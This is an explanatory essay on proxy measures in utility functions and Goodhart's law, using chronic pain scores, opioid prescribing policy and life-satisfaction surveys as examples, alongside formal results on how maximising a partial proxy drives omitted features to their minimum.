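# Proxy measures in utility functions: trading one measure of well-being against another

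## Utility functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) with such a function tries to make the number as high as it can. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how a rational agent chooses. Engineers write them, often calling them reward or objective functions, to give a machine a goal. Suppose a clinic must choose between two plans of care for a patient. If its utility function gives 11 to the outcome of one plan and 9 to the outcome of the other, the clinic picks the first. If the clinic does not know what the plans will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome, adds up the results for each plan and picks the plan with the higher total.

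The numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. Doubling them all, or adding 50 to each, leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so decision theorists normally treat two utility functions as the same if a change of this sort turns one into the other. The agent's choices depend on the order of the outcomes and, where the agent is uncertain, on the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

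### Why the function has to be computable

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes the simplest kind of optimisation as arg max, which takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. Demski and Garrabrant think most optimisation is some variant on this. An agent can only use arg max if it can work out a score for the actions it considers, so somebody has to supply a function that turns things the agent can observe or predict into a number. No instrument measures a patient's well-being directly, but the function can return ten minus the pain score that the patient reports.

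Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising some utility function. One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, argues that this result doesn't remove the need to specify the function, because the axioms put no limit on what the function is. An agent that cared only about handing out as many tablets as possible could obey all the axioms. Telling the agent to learn the patient's preferences doesn't help much either, since, as Neth points out, learning someone's preferences and learning their utility function are the same task under suitable assumptions. The theorems are more useful for describing an agent that already wants the right things than for specifying what an agent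 should want.

The true value is what the person specifying the utility function cares about, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. A proxy is a measured quantity, or a function of several, that the agent pursues in place of the true value. Neth describes a dilemma between broad and narrow utility functions. A broad function is sensitive to many features of the world and may well capture what people value, but typically no one can write it out and use it. A narrow function is sensitive to a few features, such as money, and is easy to write out, but hardly anyone would accept it as a full account of what they value.

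In practice, people use narrow proxies, such as test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. This is reasonable in itself. A clinic without any measure would have trouble comparing care plans, and a pain score that falls from 8 to 3 usually means the patient feels better.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the standard name for what goes wrong with proxies, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other upsets of 1973 and 1974 would have loosened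 some of them in any case, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in exactly the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed the law that when policymakers try to use a statistical regularity for control, it "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, and says it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still uses this wording.

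The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, and draws on a similar line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's differ slightly in meaning. Goodhart's is about the collapse of a relationship between a quantity that a bank can steer and one that it cares about. Strathern's is about the measure alone and, taken literally, implies that no measure stays good once it becomes a target. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects to that reading with the example of a thermostat, which both measures and targets the temperature of a room without making temperature a bad measure of anything. Likewise, the number of smallpox infections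 is a very good measure of progress against smallpox, even when it is the target. Davies concludes that one should target the thing one cares about, not something one believes to be related to it, even if the related thing is much easier to measure. This is good advice when the thing one cares about can be measured directly, but well-being cannot, so someone who wants an agent to promote it has to choose among proxies.

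### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from its goal

The "pressure" Goodhart refers to can be defined more exactly as optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely an agent searches for outcomes that score well on its objective. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model this simply. Each possible state of the world, s, has a true value G(s), which the decision-maker does not know well enough to act on, and a measured value M(s). The decision-maker accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, and raising c applies more pressure. They then distinguish four mechanisms by which pressure can break the link between M and G.

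The most basic form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. The measure M equals the true value G plus some noise. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has noise in its favor, so G falls predictably short of M. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, a state that measures 10 has an expected true value of 5. A clinic that tries forty treatments and adopts the one with the lowest reported pain will have chosen it partly because its patients happened to answer on good days.

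This happens with every inexact measure, but it need not do any harm. Whether it does depends largely on how the errors are distributed. In the bell-curve case, the state with the highest M is still the best bet. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a mathematical paper, analyses the same equation and gives only a very weak version of the law for normally distributed errors. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous true values, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, and choosing a higher score there tends to mean choosing a worse state.

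Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on giving values to AI systems, includes an example in which some estimates are noisier than others. An agent estimates the value of ten actions. Five have a true value of 10 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five have a true value of −20 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of 100. The estimates are all unbiased, but the agent will probably choose one of the bad five (about nine times in ten, on a rough calculation), because the highest of five noisy estimates usually exceeds the highest of five precise ones. The effect grows with the number of options the agent considers, which is why a wider search counts as more pressure.

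Extremal failure can occur when an agent pushes a measure to an extreme, beyond the ordinary cases from which people learned how it relates to a goal. The relationship may have been an approximation all along, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or it may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can take and the gauge starts to read low. Over the middle of the scale, a lower pain score may go with a more active life, while a score of zero that a doctor achieves by heavy sedation goes with hardly any activity.

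Causal failure happens when the decision-maker changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. People in less pain ask for fewer painkillers, but a clinic that makes painkillers harder to ask for will reduce requests without reducing pain. The number of requests might still be a fair indicator of which patients are in less pain, as long as nobody interferes with the requests. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this failure can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship. A planner may have a correct model of wind speeds in a valley and, relying on it, build so many windmills that the wind speeds change.

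The adversarial mechanism needs a second agent with goals of its own. If a hospital pays its clinics for low pain scores, a clinic can earn the money by sending away the patients whose pain is hardest to treat. Hennessy and Goodhart analyze a case of this kind, in which a statistician publishes a formula for scoring people. The formula multiplies each person's characteristics by weights and adds the results, and people can fake the characteristics at a cost. When that cost rises with the square of the amount faked, each person fakes a characteristic in proportion to its weight. Doubling a weight therefore doubles the faking, and because the formula multiplies the faked amount by the weight, the resulting error in the score quadruples.

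Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed, and a forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional kind in particular does not feel like what the original law was about. Goodhart's own explanation is closest to the adversarial kind: people change their behaviour once there is a target to meet, and the authorities are tempted to fudge things so they can claim success. But the regressional kind may well have played a part in 1975 too. The banks had picked the measures of money with the steadiest records, and anything picked for an unusually good record tends to do worse afterwards, whether or not it becomes a target. Goodhart's observations do not separate this effect from the adversarial one.

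### Three kinds of proxy

Neth follows a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020 and describes a state of the world as a list of n numbers, one for each feature that affects how good the state is. The true utility function depends on all n numbers.

A subset proxy depends on only k of the n features that matter to the true value. Such proxies arise when some features are easy to measure and others are not. For example, if a pain score alone is the proxy for well-being, whether the patient can work or see friends is an omitted feature, meaning one that matters to the true value but does not appear in the proxy. Neth spends most of the paper on subset proxies, partly because one can prove that, when resources are limited, an agent that maximizes a subset proxy drives the omitted features as low as they can go.

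A proxy can also include all the right features but combine them wrongly. In Neth's example, the true value is αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so people use the plain sum x + y. If a patient cares three times as much about being able to do things as about relief, the true value is relief plus three times ability. The plain sum ranks 7 of relief with 2 of ability (9) above 2 of relief with 6 of ability (8), but the true value of the first is 13 and of the second 20. A proxy may also have too simple a form, for instance if it adds up things that are only worth much in combination.

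The remaining kind, a correlated proxy, shares no features with the true value. People measure it because they believe it is correlated with what they care about. For example, a clinic might count requests for painkillers to track pain.

Real measures often have more than one of these faults. A pain chart leaves out what the patient is able to do, and it is also only a correlate of the pain, because it records the patient's answer to a question. The faults are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. An omitted feature needs another measure, wrong weights need better knowledge of what the person would give up for what, and a loose correlation needs a better instrument, if there is one.

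### A patient in chronic pain

Take one person with chronic pain, whose doctors must divide their care between relieving the pain and helping the person to live as he or she wants. Let x be relief from that one pain. Let y be the ability to do what matters to the person, which might be work, or gardening, or looking after a grandchild. Neither can go below 0. Money, clinic time and the patient's own stamina are all limited, and the example puts these limits into one rule:

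x² + y² ≤ 100

Because the amounts are squared, each additional unit of relief or ability uses more resources than the one before. Raising relief from 3 to 4 uses 7 units of resources (16 less 9), while raising it from 8 to 9 uses 17. Putting all the resources into relief gives 10 units of relief and no ability, written (10, 0), and putting them all into ability gives (0, 10). Neth uses a similar example, with happiness and beauty as the two features and a different rule for the resources they require.

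The frontier is the set of achievable outcomes in which no measure can go up without another going down. Here it is the quarter-circle x² + y² = 100, which includes the points (6, 8) and (8, 6). Inside the curve, there are resources to spare, so one good can increase without reducing the other.

The person starts at (3, 8), with little relief but fairly active. That uses 9 + 64 = 73 of the 100 units, so the starting point is inside the frontier. The example assumes that the true value is x + y, which is 11 at the start. It also assumes that the numbers contain no noise and that nobody cheats.

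The assumption about the true value is needed only to calculate harm. Without a true value, one could not tell whether a change that raised the proxy had left the person better or worse off. In practice the true value is not available, so whoever specifies the function can rely only on the measures.

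## Deciding what a measure of pain or happiness stands for

Each measure needs two notes before it is combined with others in a utility function. One records what the measure stands for, and the other describes a way the measure could improve while that thing gets worse. For a patient's pain score, the notes might read "how much the patient hurts" and "the patient stops telling the nurse about the pain". The second note is usually easy to write, and it is worth writing down so that whoever runs the system knows what to look out for.

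### Three roles of pain

The notes for pain need care because people use the word for three things. Pain is a bad experience, which people want to stop. It is also a signal of injury, which makes a person pull a hand off a stove or rest a broken ankle. In a clinic, it is a reported number, usually from 0 for no pain to 10 for the worst pain the patient can imagine. These tend to move together, so people seldom separate them. Someone with a newly broken ankle has an injury, hurts and gives a high number. But a utility function that rewards "less pain" could be meant to reduce any of the three, and each can change without the others.

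Children with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, bite their tongues, burn their hands and walk on broken bones without noticing, and many badly damage their joints over time. They feel no pain, so they would truthfully report a pain score of 0. An agent that used the score as a sign of injury would wrongly conclude that they were uninjured.

Painkillers can lower anyone's pain score while an injury remains. A runner who takes enough of them to keep running on a small foot fracture truthfully gives a low score, but the fracture may get worse. In much chronic pain, the tissue has healed, or doctors can find no damage that accounts for the pain, but the patient still hurts. *The Fifth Vital Sign* (Fernandes, 2010), a column by a pain specialist who treats American veterans, describes persistent pain as a case where the symptom is the disease. A painkiller hides less from such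 a patient than from the runner. A clinic can't tell from the pain score which kind of patient it has, so someone has to examine the patient.

The number can also change while the pain stays the same. Shirley Hwang, a cancer nurse quoted in Relias Media's *Simple Solutions*, says some patients don't report their pain because they have had it for a while and think they can tolerate it, or because they put it down to age. According to *What's the score in pain assessment?*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, studies have also found health workers altering patients' scores when charting them, or substituting their own informal ratings. They may have had reason to, since patients' scores agree only modestly with what observers would estimate from behaviour or from the medical condition. But the article argues that there is no logical way to combine such estimates into a single true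 score.

A patient's reported pain score correlates more closely with the experience of pain than with injury. A clinic that wants to reduce suffering and one that wants to reduce injuries might collect the same score, but the first should worry most about patients who underreport their pain, and the second about patients on strong painkillers.

### The fifth vital sign

American hospitals are a well-known case of clinicians pursuing a pain score. Doctors had long undertreated pain, partly because nobody routinely asked about it. In 1996 James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, argued that patients would have a much better chance of proper treatment if staff assessed pain as zealously as the four traditional vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing). The society trademarked the phrase "Pain: The 5th Vital Sign". The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA),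 which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, adopted a national pain strategy in 1998. Under its rules, according to Fernandes, staff had to enter the patient's score from 0 to 10 in the medical record, and a score of 4 or more was supposed to trigger a full assessment and prompt treatment.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued pain standards in 2001. Its part in the campaign is disputed. Fernandes writes that the Commission declared pain the fifth vital sign, but one of its executive vice presidents denies a similar claim in a letter, *Dismantling the opioid crisis* (2019). The confusion may come from the examples the Commission published with the standards. According to the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons (2019), these included the VA's scheme until 2002, when the Commission removed it after people raised concerns.

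The score stood for untreated pain, and recording it was meant to lead to treatment. Mularski and colleagues compared medical records from before and after the campaign began at one VA clinic in Los Angeles. They could not detect any improvement in how staff evaluated or treated pain in the following year. *Pain as the fifth vital sign*, a paper on Portuguese hospitals, points out that this study covered a single clinic, which managed pain by intensity scores alone. It cites several studies in which fewer patients reported moderate or severe pain after other hospitals had put the programme properly into practice.

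Hospitals can easily record pain more often without treating more of it. *Pain-free hospital implementation* describes a referral hospital in Ethiopia that increased its use of pain as a fifth vital sign from 15.4% to 92.3% during a project. That is a large change in what staff do, but a hospital that took the percentage as its objective could reach 100% by writing a number in every chart without treating anyone.

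A 2005 before-and-after study by Vila and colleagues comes closer to showing harm. Their hospital had introduced an algorithm that based pain treatment on the patient's numerical pain score. Fernandes reports that patients' satisfaction with their pain control then improved significantly, but adverse reactions involving opioid over-sedation more than doubled. Over-sedation is dangerous because it can slow or stop breathing. The algorithm took the pain score as its input and had no term for sedation, so sedation was an omitted feature.

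The study has no comparison group, however, so some other change at the hospital in the same years could have contributed. Staff may also have become better at noticing and recording over-sedation. It is also hard to tell from a doubling how many patients were harmed. If many patients had less pain and a few more had a serious reaction, someone has to decide how much relief is worth one such reaction to judge whether the change was good overall.

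These findings are much weaker support for blaming the American opioid epidemic on the campaign, as some writers do. Among other changes at the time, manufacturers promoted opioids aggressively, especially a slow-release form of oxycodone that went on sale in 1995. *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain*, a review of treatments, says that the campaign alone cannot account for the growth in that drug's sales. The campaign and the marketing also overlapped. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* reports that drug companies paid for some of the teaching material on pain that the Joint Commission distributed, or employed the people who wrote it. If a hospital adopted pain scores and received the marketing in the same few years, its prescribing records cannot show how much each contributed.

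### Measuring pain and function separately

The Joint Commission later revised its rules, and hospitals had to meet the new requirements by January 2018. Its *Pain assessment and management standards for hospitals* (2017) gives the reasoning behind them. According to *Cancer pain assessment and management*, the requirements treat numerical pain scores alone as inadequate and stress the need to assess how pain affects what the patient can do.

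In *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*, Krebs, Gravely and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 240 patients with chronic back pain, or arthritis pain in the hip or knee, to opioids or other painkillers, and measured both pain and function for a year. They measured function with seven questions about how much pain interfered with the patient's life, and pain intensity with four questions about how bad the pain was. Both scales run from 0 to 10, with higher scores worse, and they took 1 point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

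| After 12 months | Opioids | Other painkillers |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with life (0–10) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Pain intensity (0–10) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Patients whose interference fell by 30% or more | 59.0% | 60.7% |
| Patients whose pain intensity fell by 30% or more | 41.0% | 53.9% |
| Symptoms from the medication (0–19) | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The two groups did about equally well on function. The opioid group had more side effects and slightly more pain, a statistically significant difference of less than 1 point. Since the patients on opioids got no extra pain relief, this trial is not an example of trading function for relief.

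The trial shows that function and pain intensity are different measures. In the opioid group, 69 patients improved by 30% or more on function, but only 48 did so on pain. At least 21 patients therefore improved by that much on function but not on pain, and a clinic that used only the pain score would have counted them as failures.

In both groups, the clinicians adjusted each patient's medication to improve a short score that combined pain intensity with its interference in enjoyment and activity, and to make progress towards the patient's own goals. Because they were trying to improve both pain and function, the trial is not evidence of what happens to function when doctors pursue pain intensity alone. Observational studies come closer to answering that question, and they link long-term opioid treatment with worse function and fewer returns to work. Krebs and colleagues suggest that overprescribing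 and a shortage of other pain care may explain those results better than a direct effect of the drugs.

The trial has other limits. The patients knew which drugs they were getting, though Krebs and colleagues think any resulting bias would have favoured opioids. The trial also excluded people who were already on long-term opioid treatment, and was too small to estimate rates of death or addiction.

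The function scale records the patient's opinion of how much pain gets in the way, so a patient who has given up gardening may report that pain now interferes with very little.

### Satisfaction surveys and opioid prescribing

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals partly according to a survey of their patients. For some years the survey asked how often staff had kept the patient's pain well under control and how often they had done everything they could to help with it. Many doctors feared that these questions encouraged hospitals to give out opioids to raise their ratings. This fear assumes that the payment rule changed what doctors prescribed and that prescribing more opioids raises the scores, and each claim needs separate evidence.

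The payment rule seems to have had some effect on the scores. Liu, Gauri and Jindal, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021), matched comparable groups and compared how their scores changed over several years. They found that pain management was the only measure that improved in response to the payments. This result is equally consistent with hospitals controlling pain better, which was the purpose of the payments, and with hospitals giving out too many opioids.

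Several clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* said that the payment rule, along with the idea of pain as a vital sign, contributed to inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor greatly overestimated the incentive, believing that a hospital does not get paid if it fails to control pain. A speaker at a Medicare webinar (Quality Reporting Center, 2016) called the effect of the pain questions on a hospital's total payment negligible. But people act on what they believe about an incentive, so even a tiny payment could have changed how some clinicians prescribed. Interviews can't establish how many changed their prescribing, or by how much.

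The evidence is better on whether prescribing more opioids raises the scores, and most of it suggests that it does not, at least after surgery. Lee and colleagues studied 31,481 patients at 47 hospitals in Michigan. They found no relationship between opioid prescribing after operations and the survey's pain scores, according to AHRQ's *Postoperative opioid prescribing and the pain scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment* (2017), a US government summary. The Hospitalist reports that the fifth of hospitals that prescribed least averaged 69.5 out of 100 for pain management, and the fifth that prescribed most averaged 69.1.

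Teams at 43 Michigan hospitals cut the average opioid prescription after nine common operations from 26 pills to 18 within a year, and OR Manager reports that patients' ratings of their pain and satisfaction stayed the same. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) also found no change in satisfaction, among 113 hip patients who had surgery before or after their hospital adopted a policy of prescribing less. Only 25 of them had surgery after the change, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

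The patients in the Michigan programme took about half of the pills they received. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* mentions another study in which patients took 28%. Cutting pills that patients would not have taken should not affect their pain, so these results don't predict what would happen if doctors cut further. They also give little evidence about emergency departments or chronic pain. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration*, a study of children in an emergency department, reports that some studies of adults found a link between pain treatment and patients' ratings, while others found none.

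None of these studies measured whether the payment rule made doctors prescribe more opioids. Even if opioids do not raise the scores, doctors could have mistakenly believed that they do and prescribed them for that reason for years.

Medicare's managers proposed in 2016 to take the pain questions out of the payment formula without settling the matter, conceding that there was "no empirical evidence of this effect", as Pain News Network's *Medicare Drops Pain Questions in Patient Survey* reports. The stated reason for the final rule, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016) welcomed, was to remove any financial pressure that clinicians "may feel" to overprescribe.

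They also changed the survey. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the new questions were about how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. These questions measure communication about pain, so a hospital could improve its scores by discussing pain at length with every patient while relieving less of it than before.

### Single questions about happiness and life satisfaction

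A pain score covers one symptom, so a natural remedy is to ask people to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. They can take pain, work, family and anything else into account, and nobody has to list or weight these in advance. But each person still weights them when answering, and that weighting may not match what the person would choose.

In 2012, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones tested whether questions about happiness or life satisfaction capture everything people care about. They gave people hypothetical choices and asked which option they would take and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with their lives. The two answers should always agree if these questions capture everything, but they did not always agree. People were more likely to choose the option with the higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied.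 In Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, Kimball and three other economists take this as a sign that happiness questions give too little weight to income and what it buys. They think traditional economic statistics probably give these too much weight.

The result could also be explained by people choosing badly. Someone who takes the better-paid job while expecting to be less happy in it may be giving in to habit or to other people's expectations. The four economists reply that the differences are systematic and persist under conditions where such explanations are less plausible. A hypothetical choice is also only a prediction of what one would do, although the economists cite evidence from real choices as well.

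Their more general argument is about what happens when a government adopts such a measure as its goal. Suppose people care equally about their comfort today and their children's education, but their life-satisfaction answers give comfort three times the weight of education. As long as a country gets richer and both improve, satisfaction rises along with what people care about, so it looks like a good measure. Now suppose a government with a fixed budget tries to raise satisfaction by moving money from schools to comfort. Comfort rises by 2 and education falls by 4. Satisfaction rises by 2 (three times 2, minus 4), but the total that people care about falls by 2.

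The harm in this example comes from combining wrong weights with a fixed budget, even though the government means well and people answer the survey honestly. A fixed budget forces the government to choose among good things, and it will favour those the measure overweights. Kimball and his colleagues name education, foreign aid and basic income support as areas where it might then spend too little. They write that to guarantee the measure could not backfire as a target, one would have to be sure that it could never rise while overall well-being fell.

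Hardly any single question could meet that condition. They favour an index that combines answers to many questions, weighted by how much of one thing people would give up for another, though they admit that this approach also has unsolved problems.

### Whether felt pain is a proxy or the value itself

Some philosophers and psychologists think that pain and happiness are only measures themselves, rather than the things a measure should capture. Lieder argues for this in *Against maximizing happiness*, an essay addressed to effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can). He compares pleasure and pain to school grades, because part of the brain produces them as feedback on how well a person is doing at their goals. This feedback is useful but imperfect. Depression makes people feel worse without good reason, and procrastinating can feel better than working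 towards something one cares about.

Happiness can also be raised without bringing people closer to their goals, which Lieder compares to fighting global warming by tinkering with thermometers. He imagines a button that stimulates the brain's reward centres, so that a person feels as much pleasure as possible and does nothing else for the rest of his life. Pressing it would maximise happiness but derail everything the person had wanted to do. Lieder tentatively suggests that the target should be some version of empowering beings to achieve their goals, with happiness and suffering kept as signs of progress.

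Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, reject the comparison of pain to a thermometer reading. A thermometer reading matters only because it indicates the temperature, but severe pain is bad for the person who has it even if it indicates nothing, as with chronic pain that persists long after an injury has healed. For a hedonist, only the pain score is a proxy, and it stands for the felt pain.

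The running example raises a problem for Lieder's view. If pain matters only as a sign of failure to reach goals, then a patient who achieves everything he sets out to do is no worse off for being in severe pain the whole time, which is hard to believe. Lieder can answer that nearly everybody has an implicit goal of not being in pain, so this patient is failing at one of his goals. That seems right, and it brings the goal view much closer to hedonism in practice. The two views still differ about a patient who sincerely says that he doesn't mind the pain and cares only about his work. On the goal view there may be nothing to fix, while a hedonist still thinks the pain makes his life worse, though other pleasures may outweigh it.

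The button is the harder case for the hedonist. Some hedonists would accept that life under stimulation is the best one available. Others reply that no such button exists and that pleasure mostly comes with friends, projects and the other parts of a good life. But that only shows that pleasure is a good proxy at present. Anyone who would refuse the button if it existed already thinks that something besides pleasure matters.

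Someone can refuse to press the button and still believe that the active patient's pain is bad in itself, not only as a sign of something else, because they can hold that felt pain and the achievement of goals both matter in their own right. These cases are better evidence that each view leaves something out than that either is wrong about what it includes.

The function someone would write for the patient depends on which view they hold. A hedonist would want a term for how the patient feels, added up over time, and would try to get honest, frequent reports of those feelings. The ability to garden would matter to a hedonist because of the enjoyment it brings. If the reports already captured that enjoyment, a separate term for gardening would count it twice.

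On Lieder's view, the main term would be progress towards the patient's own goals. The pain score would count only as far as the patient wants less pain, and would otherwise serve as a warning that something may be wrong. This function also has a weakness, because a patient who gives up gardening and aims only to watch television can achieve all of his goals. Someone who thinks that relief and ability both matter would include them as separate terms, as in the running example, which sets the true value at x + y.

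### Measures for the patient in chronic pain

A single answer often reflects both relief and ability, though the running example treats them as separate numbers. After an injection in her spine, one of Fernandes's patients wrote to him that she could cook dinner, do the dishes and go out at night, had been square dancing twice, and would call it 80% better. Her 80% partly reflects what she could do. If a clinic added that figure to a separate score for her activities, it would double-count the dancing. The clinic could reduce the overlap by asking about pain at set times of day and, separately, about activities the patient had named at the start.

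The table gives the two notes for some measures the clinic might consider. The pain score appears twice because the clinic could use it either to track the patient's suffering or to watch for new damage.

| Measure | What it stands for | How it could improve while that gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pain score at clinic visits | How much the patient hurts (relief, x) | The patient saves his tablets for the days of his appointments and hurts more on the others |
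| Pain score, as a warning of damage | The state of the joint or tissue | A stronger painkiller lets him overuse a joint that he should rest |
| Rating of how much pain interferes with life | What the patient can do (ability, y) | He gives up gardening, so there is less for pain to interfere with |
| Steps per day | What the patient can do (ability, y) | He walks laps of the corridor and is too tired to look after his grandchild |
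| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | The patient's well-being as a whole | The care plan makes him more comfortable but costs him his job, and his answer gives too little weight to the lost income |

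## Working out when pursuing one measure does harm

Suppose the clinic gives an agent relief from pain, x, as its only target. The patient in the running example starts at (3, 8), where the true value, relief plus ability, is 11. This uses only 73 of the 100 units of resources, so at first the agent can raise relief without reducing ability. Relief rises from 3 to 6, ability stays at 8, and the true value rises to 14. At (6, 8) all the resources are in use. The agent can then raise relief only by taking resources away from ability, which moves the patient along the frontier.

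| Relief, x | Ability, y | True value, x + y | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11 | Start |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | The resources run out |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | The best achievable outcome |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | |
| 9.94 | 1.06 | 11 | Back to the starting value |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | The most relief possible |

At first the trade helps the patient, who gains 1.07 of relief and loses 0.93 of ability between (6, 8) and (7.07, 7.07). After that, the loss of ability outweighs the gain in relief. Ability falls about twice as fast as relief rises near (9, 4.36), and about seven times as fast near (9.9, 1.41). Everything past (7.07, 7.07) is overoptimisation, which means pursuing a proxy beyond the point where further gains in it lower the true value. Most of the damage comes at the very end, and the patient is worse off than at the start only once relief passes 9.94.

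On this path, the agent reduces ability only when it needs the resources, but nothing in its objective requires that. Going straight from (3, 8) to (4, 0) would also raise relief, but would cut the true value from 11 to 4.

Another patient starts at (4, 4), with a true value of 8. This start uses only 32 units, so the agent can raise relief to 9.17 before it has to cut ability, and the true value rises to 13.17. It then falls to 10 as the patient reaches (10, 0). The end point is the same as before, but this patient's true value has risen by 2 overall.

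### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Any agent that raises relief as far as possible must end at (10, 0), whatever route it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, which Neth follows, each feature has a lower bound, like the 0 for relief and ability. True utility and cost both increase whenever any feature increases, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit. In the running example, the cost is x² + y² and the limit is 100. The agent receives a subset proxy, which increases with each feature it counts. Over time, the agent moves through feasible states towards the highest feasible proxy score.

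Their Theorem 1 is that if the agent settles in some state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. Suppose the agent had settled at (8, 6), with ability still above 0. Cutting ability from 6 to 5 would free 11 units of resources (36 less 25), enough to raise relief from 8 to 8.66. The proxy depends only on relief, so this would raise its score. (8, 6) therefore does not have the highest score, and the agent cannot have settled there. The same argument rules out any other state in which an omitted feature is above its lower bound.

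The argument holds only if the agent has some use for the resources it frees. If no treatment could raise relief beyond 9, cutting ability below 4.36 would gain the agent nothing, and it would have no reason either to do so or to avoid it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and add that the state it describes may not even be a bad one. In Neth's example, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the agent maximises y. The agent ends at (0, 5), with x at its minimum. This state also has the highest true value, because a unit of y adds twice as much value as a unit of x but counts the same towards the limit.

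Neth also points out that the proof never uses the assumption that the true value increases with the features the proxy counts, so the theorem covers some correlated proxies too. Suppose all that matters to a patient is time with her grandchild, but the clinic counts her steps. Active patients tend to have more of both, but both use up the same stamina, so an agent that maximises steps will reduce the time with the grandchild to nothing. Neth suggests this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

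### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm

Theorem 1 is about where the omitted features end up. To show that harm follows, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition relating true utility to the cost limit. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every level of true utility u, the set of states within the cost limit that have a true utility of at least u is compact. In this kind of space, a set is compact if it includes its own edge and does not go on forever in any direction. Loosely, if someone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result either exceeds the cost limit or is bad.

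By the paper's Theorem 2, Compactness holds if and only if pursuing any subset proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. More exactly, for every subset proxy, every utility level u and every omitted feature, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, provided that the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough.

The proof that Compactness leads to harm resembles the one for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with a true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. The omitted feature's lower bound is low enough that the feature can always be reduced further, so an agent in that state can lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, which raises the score. The highest scores therefore lie where true utility is below u, and an agent that keeps raising its score must eventually end up there.

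Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when to expect Compactness. Roughly, it holds when a feature gives less and less value per unit of resources as it grows, either because further units add less value or because they take more resources. In the running example, additional relief always adds the same value, but it uses resources nine times as fast when relief is at 9 as when it is at 1.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about four features, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls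 below its starting level. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of features.

Whether pursuing the proxy does harm in this example depends largely on the starting point. Suppose that the lower bounds are 0 and that the proxy is the plain sum of its two features. The agent then ends with 7.07 of each of those features and none of the other two, for a total of 14.14. An equal split of 5 each would give 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, so there is a lot to lose. If the system started with a total of 10, pursuing the proxy would raise the total to 14.14.

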